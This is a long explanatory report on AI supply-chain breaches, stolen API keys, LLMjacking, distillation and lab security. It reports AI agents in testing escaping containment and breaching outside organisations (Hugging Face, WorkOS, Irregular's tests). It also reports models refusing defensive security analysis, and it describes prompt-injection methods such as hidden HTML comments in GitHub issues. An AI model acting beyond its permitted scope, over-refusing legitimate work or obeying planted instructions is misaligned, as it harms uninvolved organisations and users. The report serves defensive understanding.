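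The group searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to Amazon and Snowflake accounts. Customer records are worth searching because companies often keep support tickets in the same system. Cloudflare, which provides network and security services to many websites, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity linked to them.

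Other victims included Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, whose investigators later worked on the Fireworks breach. Both are large security companies, but their own defenses had little to act on because the data moved between two outside services without crossing their networks.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. This cut off every customer's connection at once, even for those who hadn't heard about the theft. But any keys the thieves had already found in the records still worked until their owners replaced them. The thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read mail in a small number of Google accounts, so companies had to check more than Salesforce.

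### Vercel: one employee's AI tool

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that attackers had entered some of its internal systems, and it traced the attack to Context.ai, a small company that makes an AI tool. A Vercel employee had connected the tool to a work Google account and given it broad permissions. After compromising Context.ai, the attackers used that connection to take over the employee's account, then moved into Vercel's systems.

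Once inside Vercel, the attackers could read some customers' environment variables. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from displaying its value again, and Vercel found no evidence that the attackers had read any variables marked this way. But a shop that had saved its payment service key in an unmarked variable, for example, had to assume the key had been stolen.

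Someone at Vercel had connected an AI tool to a work account, and the resulting clean-up reached customers of Vercel's customers, who had probably never heard of Context.ai. AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) says that the company, a Vercel customer, replaced its own platform's secrets and checked how its services handled keys. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data, but still advised all its customers to replace their API keys.

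A company may spend weeks reviewing a supplier before signing a contract, but an employee can connect a new AI tool in a minute. If the company allows such connections without approval, its security team may not find out until something goes wrong. Vercel's security therefore depended on a company that its security team may never have assessed.

### Why each step looks normal

A service checks that a credential is valid and permits the request, but not who is holding it. The attackers passed both checks at Uber's and Cursor's storage and at Salesforce, without having to guess a password or break any encryption. An ordinary log might show only that Fireworks had read files or that Drift had fetched records.

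Monitoring can still flag unusual behavior, such as a login from a new place or a sudden large download. This sometimes works, as when Cursor noticed its intruder. But a supplier that trains models has good reasons to copy a whole dataset overnight, and it may do so from rented machines whose addresses keep changing. An alarm sensitive enough to catch a thief could also go off whenever the supplier does this routine work, and staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

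A credential can also give an attacker more access than its listed permissions suggest. Cursor's key for Fireworks could only read one storage area, but the attacker could use credentials found there to enter other systems, and credentials found in those systems to enter more. An attacker who could at first only read old records was eventually able to change software on other people's machines, although no single credential allowed both. Somebody reviewing the first key alone might reasonably have rated it low risk.

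How far a breach spreads therefore depends heavily on whether the stolen data contains more credentials. Uber's attacker got license images, which are valuable to identity thieves but can't be used to log in to other accounts. Cursor's attacker got working passwords and keys, and continued the attack. The Drift thieves also found keys, though Cloudflare replaced its own before it saw any misuse.

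## What do thieves do with stolen AI keys?

The thieves who searched Drift's customer records were looking for keys to other systems. A key to an AI model is worth stealing even if it gives access to nothing else, because the thief can use it for LLMjacking.

Stealing keys from one victim at a time is slow. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers and that criminals released for free on August 2, 2026. It contained only 24 working AI API keys, about one for every 245 computers. Sellers give away such data to attract subscribers, so the data they charge for may contain more keys. Even so, a thief can save a lot of work by stealing from a company that stores its customers' keys in one place.

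### Braintrust, May 2026

Braintrust makes software for testing and monitoring AI applications. If a bank wants to know which of three models answers its customers' questions best, Braintrust can send all three the same questions and compare the answers. To do this, it needs the bank's key for each model provider.

Attackers got into one of Braintrust's Amazon cloud accounts, which probably gave them access to customers' AI keys. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust discovered the intrusion on May 4 after a report of suspicious behavior. It emailed customers the next day and recommended that they all replace their stored keys.

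*Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a notice in which Braintrust said it had so far confirmed one victim, and that three more customers had reported suspicious spikes in their AI usage. A faulty program can also cause a spike, so those three may not have been victims. A customer whose usage looked normal could still have had its key copied.

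Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that Braintrust had likely stored keys belonging to Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe, among others. He called such tools "a credential warehouse". None of the companies he named is known to have lost money.

### The OpenCode Console, October 2026

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, and Console is its optional online service for teams. For example, the manager of a design studio can save the studio's OpenAI key in Console once. Console then adds the key to each programmer's requests, and the programmers never see it. This protects the studio from a careless employee, but it also means Console holds the keys of many teams.

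On the night of October 16, an intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, and that OpenCode emailed them the next morning telling them to replace their keys. The OpenCode app stores keys on the user's computer, so people who used only the app were safe.

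OpenCode has not said how many people make up the 1.4%. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) cites the chief executive's claim in July that OpenCode had about 13 million monthly users. That figure covers the whole tool, so it can't be used to estimate the number of victims.

The owner has to revoke a stolen key in the provider's own settings. Deleting the stored copy is not enough, as with LiteLLM's master key. A budget set in Console doesn't help either, because the thief sends requests straight to the provider. Even a revoked key may keep working for a short time. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* mentions Aikido's finding that deleted Google keys stayed usable for up to 23 minutes.

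The attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours, according to its co-founder Dax Raad. The team used AI models to analyze the attackers' code, but the models eventually began to refuse because the code triggered their safety filters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave the team access to models that refuse defensive security work less often.

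### From a stolen key to a resale business

Thieves test a stolen key first, because it may no longer work or may work only with cheap models. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes how the first known LLMjackers stole cloud credentials in 2024 and checked which models each account could use. Later attackers also tried to switch on models that the owner had never enabled, so a company that has never used AI through its cloud account could still receive a bill for it. The attacker behind the October LiteLLM release was testing stolen Amazon logins within hours.

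Thieves prefer strong, new models, presumably because these cost the most to buy legitimately. Morin notes that attackers added DeepSeek-V3 to their targets within days of its release. After the OpenCode breach, the thieves immediately targeted the top models, according to 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026).

A thief can sell access through a reverse proxy, a server that sits between the buyers and the model provider. The proxy forwards the buyers' questions to the provider using one of the stolen keys. The buyers never see the keys, so they can't copy them and stop paying. If a victim revokes one key, the proxy can switch to another. OpenCode's Console works in much the same way, except that its customers supply their own keys.

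Cohen and Fogel (2026) studied one such business for the security company Pillar in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Their decoy AI servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. According to a summary of the same name by the blogger mrdecentralize, automated scanners looked for AI servers left open to the internet. Other machines tested the servers and any API keys and listed the available models. A marketplace then sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

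At those discounts, a buyer pays $400 to $600 for usage that costs the victim $1,000. The seller pays nothing for the usage itself, so almost any price is profitable. This campaign mainly looked for unprotected servers, but stolen keys can supply the same kind of marketplace. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that hackers had been stealing AI access tokens for LLMjacking. Fireworks blames its breach on a group in this trade.

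Thieves also trade in session tokens, which let a buyer use someone else's Claude subscription without the password. Okta found 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services in the August data, 164 of which had not expired. Okta sells protection against this kind of theft. Its statement that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens depends on counting Google logins, which work for all of Google's services, not only its AI products.

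### How fast the charges add up

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word (unrelated to access tokens). Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens, and a thief's program keeps 50 requests running at once, each producing 100 tokens a second. That makes 18 million tokens an hour, which costs the key's owner $180, plus a charge for the text the thief sends in. If the owner doesn't check the account until nine and a half hours later, after a night's sleep, the output alone will have cost about $1,700.

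One OpenCode user reported losing that amount. Another reported charges of $281 on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key, according to The Hacker News. FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) shows an account with more than $700 of OpenAI charges in one day. These are the users' own reports, and people with large bills are more likely to post about them.

A prepaid balance limits the loss only if automatic top-ups are off. 新智元 reports that the thieves emptied some balances and triggered top-ups. The theft can also interrupt a victim's business. FintecDaily describes a developer who ran live services on a Google Cloud account that stopped working when the sudden usage set off Google's fraud controls.

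Organizations have reported much larger losses. Okta lists a $25,000 bill for a software architect, $600,000 in credits at METR, an AI testing organization, and nearly $1 million at another organization. The thief in the example above would need to run about 1,160 requests at once to reach the $100,000 a day that Mandiant has seen. Providers limit how much each account can use, and large customers often have higher limits, so a large company's key is probably worth more to a thief than a hobbyist's.

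### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer who wants a cheap chemistry tutor could ask a strong model 100,000 exam questions, save the worked solutions and train a small model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. Anthropic objects when competitors secretly distill Claude, and its commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to train competing models.

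Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accuses seven Chinese labs, including those three. It attributes the largest campaign, of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or around 860 per account.

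A distiller who steals a key from a company in Ohio can use an account that Anthropic has already accepted, in a country where it does business. If the distiller sends requests through an American server, the requests may look like the company's own. Using many keys also keeps each account under its limits and makes the distiller harder to shut out. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

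For a large company, access probably matters more than saving money. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had produced 2,000 tokens, they would have cost about $3 million at the price in the earlier example. Exchanges ten times as long would have cost about $30 million, which Alibaba could also afford.

According to Anthropic, distillers usually go through proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and often use stolen API keys. Some of these services also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI labs, so they can make money from the same stolen key twice. Someone who buys cheap access to Claude to write a business plan may therefore be supplying training data to a lab without knowing it.

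Anthropic doesn't say how much of the traffic came through stolen keys, and the campaigns it describes in detail relied on fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and the three labs named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims about pirated books. The settlement may make Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it isn't evidence about whether the labs did what Anthropic says.

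OpenCode wrote that its breach was "related to a large-scale distillation attack". It probably meant that somebody wanted the keys to collect AI models' answers and train another model on them, but it has not named anyone or explained the connection. The thieves' requests did not pass through Console, so OpenCode could not have read them there. It may have heard about the distillation from the AI providers, which were helping it respond to the breach, or guessed from the volume of use.

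Skeptics quoted by Bot Mutiny called the breach ordinary and the distillation claim unproven. The unauthorized charges don't show whether the thieves were distilling a model, because a reseller with many buyers would run up similar ones. The providers could check the requests for signs of distillation, such as thousands of similar questions or repeated instructions to write out the model's reasoning.

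### Who pays for the stolen usage?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms favor the provider when a customer's key is stolen. OpenAI (2025) makes a business customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account" and requires it to report unauthorized access promptly. OpenAI (2026), the agreement for US government customers, has the same clause. Anthropic's commercial terms for government buyers use nearly identical wording, and the company also holds consumers responsible for all activity under their accounts. None of these clauses makes an exception for use by a thief, even if the customer's supplier lost the key.

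In practice, providers have been more generous. After the OpenCode breach, OpenAI said it was working with OpenCode to refund API customers for the stolen credits, and OpenCode said refunds for unauthorized charges were underway. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the thieves had, which stopped further charges. When malware hijacked Claude users' sessions in the summer of 2026, Anthropic refunded affected users and removed their saved payment methods, according to the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026).

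These refunds don't oblige a provider to refund the next victim. A customer whose key leaks in a widely reported breach can cite the news coverage, but someone whose key is stolen by malware on a home computer may have to show that a stranger made the requests, which is difficult when the provider's records show only that the requests used a valid key.

OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* describes a subscriber, De Swardt, whose Claude usage rose from 45% to 55% of the allowance while De Swardt was doing no work. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong and ended all the account's sessions, but did not provide the itemized usage De Swardt had asked for. It refunded £44.49 for the time left on the $200-a-month subscription.

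## What do contractors, data suppliers and outside testers put at risk?

Data suppliers and outside testers often know a provider's training methods or have access to models it has decided not to release, because they need this to do their work. If a partner leaks the methods or lets strangers use a model, the provider can't fix the problem the way it can with a stolen key, by cancelling the key and refunding the charges.

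### Mercor: what the thieves took

The poisoned LiteLLM was available for about two and a half hours on March 24, 2026, but an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems until March 30 and downloaded data. Mercor, which supplies training data to several AI labs, disclosed this in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people affected. It also wrote that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity". The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of data. Copying that much in six days requires about 62 megabits a second, a speed many home internet connections can reach.

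The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the data allegedly stolen as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. It attributes these figures to the hackers and to court filings. But at least one of those filings took its figures from public reports, according to the law firm Hausfeld's page *Mercor Data Breach*, so the filings probably don't independently confirm the hackers' claims.

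In its own findings, published on June 25, Mercor (2026) wrote that the breach exposed sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It did not say how many experts were affected. The first lawsuit, filed on April 1, cites more than 40,000 people. That is about 0.8% of five million, so the two descriptions could refer to the same group.

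The labs worried instead that rivals could learn how they train their models. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, wrote that the breach may have exposed how clients choose data, label it and use it in training. For example, a lab might pay 200 tax lawyers through Mercor to write hard questions and rules for marking the answers. A rival who read the assignment would learn that the lab wants its next model to be good at tax work, and would get the marking rules as well.

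Mercor calls the effect on customers' information "very limited", because many customers have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. No lab has publicly confirmed that its training methods leaked.

### How the labs and the contractors responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether its training data had leaked, and said the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure by April 4.

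Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended all work with Mercor after a security review. The two statements conflict unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor had a strong reason to reassure its customers.

Contractors had filed at least seven class actions over Mercor's data breach by April 23, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. They allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. The screenshots could also expose other people's information. For example, if a doctor checks medical answers for Mercor while a patient's record is open in another window, a screenshot could capture that record.

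Some of the claims concern Mercor's ordinary business practices. The plaintiffs say Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used interview recordings to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. One suit alleges Mercor broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

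### Claude Mythos Preview: a contractor's access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their defenses before a wider release. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

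Anthropic has confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not name the supplier. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the supplier's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

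According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg got its account from a person familiar with the matter and checked it against screenshots and a live demonstration. The group was a handful of people in a private Discord chat who look for unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group reportedly found the model by combining this access with knowledge of Anthropic's past practices.

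The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it can't show what they had used it for. Bloomberg's source said they had avoided cybersecurity work.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the knowledge of Anthropic's practices came from data stolen from Mercor. Anthropic has not confirmed this link. If it is real, the failure to replace all of Trivy's credentials in early March contributed, through LiteLLM and then Mercor, to a leak of one of Anthropic's most restricted models, and the Mercor thieves got useful information about at least one client.

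In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not said exactly how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since then.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. That estimate is reasonable, since 50 people at each company would make 2,000. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had done so.

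### METR: a free key with no spending limit

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. METR (2026) disclosed on August 31 that someone had stolen one of its API keys in March and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but the models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, through a web application that was supposed to require a login. The researcher had built the application largely with AI, and a bug silently turned the login check off, so anyone on the internet could reach the agents for several days. An attacker found the application and got an agent to reveal the key.

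The theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day. Most victims of LLMjacking would notice that on their bill, but METR wasn't billed for its usage. The key also had no spending limit, and at the time there was no way to set one. METR regularly runs very large tests and was used to seeing strange errors, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. The developer should have been able to see the usage too, but METR apparently noticed first, since its account of the theft describes alerting the developer.

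The thief got access only to models already open to the public. METR restricts more sensitive access internally, and this researcher didn't have it. It covers unreleased models, models with their safeguards turned off, and the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. METR also holds some labs' secrets about model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

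In May, METR accidentally left a way to query unpublished test results through a public website. The database also contained some sensitive model outputs that didn't belong there. An independent security researcher found and reported the problem, and METR paid a reward.

During the same period, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models were systematically probing METR's systems and trying to phish its staff. They also probed the faulty website in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or saw any private data.

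METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and added spending alerts to its keys where possible. Researchers must now get a security review before they put an application online. METR showed its post to several AI companies before publishing it and made what it calls minor wording changes.

### Irregular: one test environment, several labs

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests the hacking abilities of new models for leading labs. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that some of the hacking in these tests had reached real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorized access at three organizations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from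 OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organizations while Irregular was testing them.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but the organizations affected had not agreed to take part in any test, and the two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that ordinary monitoring struggles during hacking tests because they are full of activity that looks like an attack, which constantly sets off alarms for suspicious behavior. Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems or leaked their data.

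Because the labs used the same tester, they were all exposed to its mistakes, just as Mercor's clients were all exposed to the risk of a breach there. But sharing a tester may also have helped the labs learn of the problem. Anthropic found the incidents in its own records and told Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a related incident, according to OpenAI (2026).

### How much access should outsiders have?

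The safest arrangement is for a lab to keep its models and data on its own machines and let outsiders work there for a limited time. A thief who breaks into an outsider's computers then finds little to steal. This seems to have helped the Mercor customers who used their own platforms.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the models had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

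That assurance is useful, but readers can't see what OpenAI removed, so they have to trust the reviewers. A lab that hosts its reviewers also controls which records they can open and how long they can stay. It could cite security to keep them away from something embarrassing.

Testers also argue that a sealed environment can produce misleading results. Irregular says controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. If a model fails to break into a simulated company only because it can't download a common tool, the lab may conclude that the model is safe, release it, and then learn that customers can make it carry out the same kind of break-in when it has internet access.

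The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, left internet access on for this reason in a July test. Models from OpenAI and another lab also acted outside the permitted area in that test. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

Labs give testers deep access, and turn off a model's safeguards for some tests, partly to learn what the model could do if somebody got around those safeguards. Anthropic says outside partners offer an independent opinion and more varied tests than it could build alone. Labs also want answers quickly. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to check each environment or negotiate extra permissions.

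Outside experts disagreed about how hard the problem is. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking internet access during such tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models, suggested that even testers who follow every best practice probably need new ones. Mittelsteadt's argument is stronger for Irregular's error, because the company had meant to isolate some of the tests, but Fredrikson's applies better to tests that need the internet. Irregular has reportedly cut off all internet access until it has a new process for containing models, which may make its tests less realistic in the meantime.

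Labs and testers could have avoided some of the exposure in these cases without weakening scrutiny. METR didn't need an unlimited key on a researcher's personal machine, or sensitive outputs in a database connected to a public website. Testers do need access to unreleased models, hidden reasoning and models without safeguards, so that exposure is harder to reduce. It seems best to keep these on the lab's machines but let the testers choose what to examine and publish, with an agreed list of secrets they must leave out.

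### Why stolen weights would be worse

No lab is known to have lost a complete set of model weights in these four incidents. RAND (2024), a study by a US research organization, explains why such a loss would be serious. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, as well as techniques the lab may have spent years developing. Someone who steals the weights gets the result of that work and needs only enough computing power to run the model.

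RAND cites an estimate of $78 million to train GPT-4, and less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens with such a model. At half a cent per thousand, a thief could process about 15.6 trillion tokens for $78 million. Both figures are old, but training a model still costs far more than answering a question with it.

Anthropic can shut down an account that is using Mythos without permission, and a developer can revoke METR's key. But if somebody copies a model's weights, the lab can't switch that copy off, see what it is doing or stop the thief from removing its safeguards. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second.

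Testers rarely need the weights, because they can send questions to a model and study its answers while the weights stay with the lab. RAND recommends interfaces that let people use the weights but make them difficult to copy. Cloud hosts and companies that run models for others present a bigger problem, because the weights have to be on their machines.

### What RAND asks about suppliers and insiders

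RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. The talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against organized criminals or insiders. A lab at level 5 could withstand a state that had made the lab a priority target. For example, a lock on a server room might stop a curious visitor, but it won't stop a technician whom a foreign government has bribed to copy a disk.

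The study identifies 38 ways to steal model weights. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, these include attacks through a lab's equipment, code written by outsiders, and suppliers' access to important systems. They also include bribery, extortion and employees who turn against the lab. A lab that checks only its own network would miss many of these.

RAND's immediate advice includes letting fewer people access the weights, setting up programs to detect insider threats, and hiring outsiders to imitate real attackers, according to its newsletter. Hiring outsiders gives another company a close look at the lab's defenses, so the lab has to protect that company's findings too. Even expert advisers make mistakes, and Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, helped write the RAND study.

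In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It expected that most labs would need to invest much more than they were planning.

The techniques that make models better need protecting as well as the weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate five-level scale for them. These techniques are harder to guard than weights, because an engineer can give one away in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Leading models' weights take up terabytes, so a lab has a better chance of noticing when somebody copies them.

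Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Security levels 1 and 2 mostly extend normal company security. Level 3 adds formal classification of secrets, separate networks, checks on suppliers and measures against insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years and government help to set up.

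A supplier with nearly five million experts, many presumably working from home, could hardly meet those top levels. A lab that wants such protection for a training method would have to keep the most revealing work in-house, or divide it among suppliers so that none could work out the whole method. In the tax example, a supplier could recruit lawyers to write the questions while the lab's own staff wrote the marking rules. A breach at the supplier would still reveal the lab's interest in tax, but not how it marks the answers.

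## Which software bugs and configuration errors expose AI services?

A bug in a login check allowed METR's key to be stolen without a poisoned package or a deceived employee. Mistakes like this can expose an AI service's data to criminals, curious strangers or the wrong customer.

### ChatGPT, March 2023: another user's answer

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to redis-py, a free library that connects Python programs to a fast data store called Redis. OpenAI kept copies of users' information in Redis so that its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request.

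The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis among many users. Each connection returned answers in the order the requests were sent, and the library used only that order to match answers to requests. Suppose Ana opens her chat list and closes the page a moment later. The server has already sent her request, but it cancels the task and returns the connection to the pool without reading the answer. Ben's request uses the connection next and receives Ana's answer, because it is the first one waiting.

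Usually this caused an error, because Ben's request expected a different kind of data. But if Ben had also asked for a list of chats, Ana's list looked valid and ChatGPT showed it to him. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a server change that accidentally caused many more cancellations, so the mix-ups became more common.

The bug may also have exposed billing details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, addresses, card expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Another person could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or looking at their own subscription page during those hours, so OpenAI believes very few subscribers' details reached a stranger.

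Pinning the library or checking its signature would not have helped, because OpenAI was running the genuine version. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a fix and added its own check that the data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. The check is probably more useful than the fix, since it can also catch similar undiscovered bugs.

### WorkOS, October 2026: four gaps in one tool

WorkOS provides login services to other software companies, including AI companies. Its sales staff use an internal tool that combines customer information from several systems. An AI testing agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment first got into the tool on October 25, 2026, and copied records in bulk on October 30. The researcher later told WorkOS that they had deleted the data.

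The records included business contacts, account histories and excerpts from support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. WorkOS found no sign that the intruder had reached the login service itself. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists four gaps in the tool's protection.

Anyone on the internet could send requests to the tool, although only staff should have been able to reach it. Restricting access to staff would have stopped the incident, unless the agent had found another way into WorkOS's network.

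The tool also accepted a weak, predictable credential meant for local development. A simple password may be reasonable for testing on a laptop with made-up customers, but this one ended up in the live version. A strong credential would probably also have stopped the agent, even with the tool open to the internet.

The tool had no rate limit, which is a cap on how many requests a user can make in a given time. A limit would have slowed the copying but not prevented it. With a limit of 100 records an hour, an intruder working day and night for five days could still have taken 12,000.

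Finally, WorkOS noticed the intruder only after the bulk copying had ended, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. An alarm on October 25 could have prevented the copying five days later, although it would not have kept the agent out.

WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger standard protections, but not this one. Unfinished changes had also left openings at OpenCode and, in the TanStack attack, at OpenAI. A company making such a change could start with the systems that are open to the internet, but WorkOS apparently didn't know this tool was one of them.

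### The accidental release of Claude Code's source

Companies that keep their source code private usually scramble it before release so that computers can run it but people can hardly read it. A source map is a file that links the scrambled code back to the original, which helps the company's programmers trace errors. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm. According to TechSpot (2026), outsiders could use it to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code.

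Anthropic blamed the source code leak on human error in packaging the release and said no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. It had made the same mistake in 2025 (NDTV, *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*, 2026). Days before the latest leak, the company had also left nearly 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026).

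Anthropic quickly withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. Some then rewrote it in other programming languages to avoid copyright takedown requests, according to pete-builds (2026), a personal page that followed the leak.

Readers of the code could see Anthropic's unannounced features and study how Claude Code decides which commands need a user's approval. Within days, according to Pete-builds, the security company Adversa AI found that very long chains of commands could bypass those checks. But outsiders couldn't use the package to run the Claude models, because it didn't contain the models' weights. They also couldn't use the code to change the copies on users' machines, because that required permission to publish as Anthropic.

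Within 24 hours, criminals had exploited the publicity by setting up fake GitHub repositories that offered the "leaked" code and delivered malware that stole credentials, according to Trend Micro (2026). The leak may therefore have been more dangerous for people who went looking for the code than for Anthropic's customers.

The readable code makes bugs easier to find, but researchers can find them without it. Microsoft (2026) describes a flaw its researchers found in April using the public code of Claude Code's GitHub component and a scrambled copy of the underlying software.

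### Prompt injection through a public issue

A GitHub issue is a post that reports a bug or requests a feature. Anyone can open one on most public projects, and some projects have a coding agent in their build pipeline that reads each new issue. If a user reports that a recipe app shows the wrong oven temperature, the agent might label the issue as a bug and propose a fix. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for this kind of work.

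Prompt injection is planting text where an AI system will read it, so that the system takes it as an instruction. An attacker could add an instruction to the oven report for the agent to include the pipeline's settings in its reply. If the agent obeys and the settings contain an API key, anyone can read the key.

The project's maintainers may not see the instruction. Microsoft found attempts in public repositories that hid the text in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but the model reads. In a copy of a well-known documentation project, someone disguised instructions as a feature request, and the bot proposed a change that would have stolen visitors' login tokens if a maintainer had accepted it. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing what works.

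### Why it resists a complete fix

A programmer can mark a customer's name as data, and the database will then never run it as a command, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no equally firm boundary between data and commands. The company's instructions and an issue filed by a stranger both reach the model as text, and the model has to infer which parts to follow.

Training and warnings make a model better at telling which instructions to follow, but they can't guarantee that it will choose correctly. The right choice can also be unclear, because a request to rename a button is an instruction from a stranger too, and the agent may be supposed to act on it. An attacker whose first attempt fails can reword it and open another issue for free.

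Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, describes prompt injection as "a property of that interface, not a bug in it". According to the notes, Anthropic warns in its documentation that attackers can get around its filter for hidden instructions.

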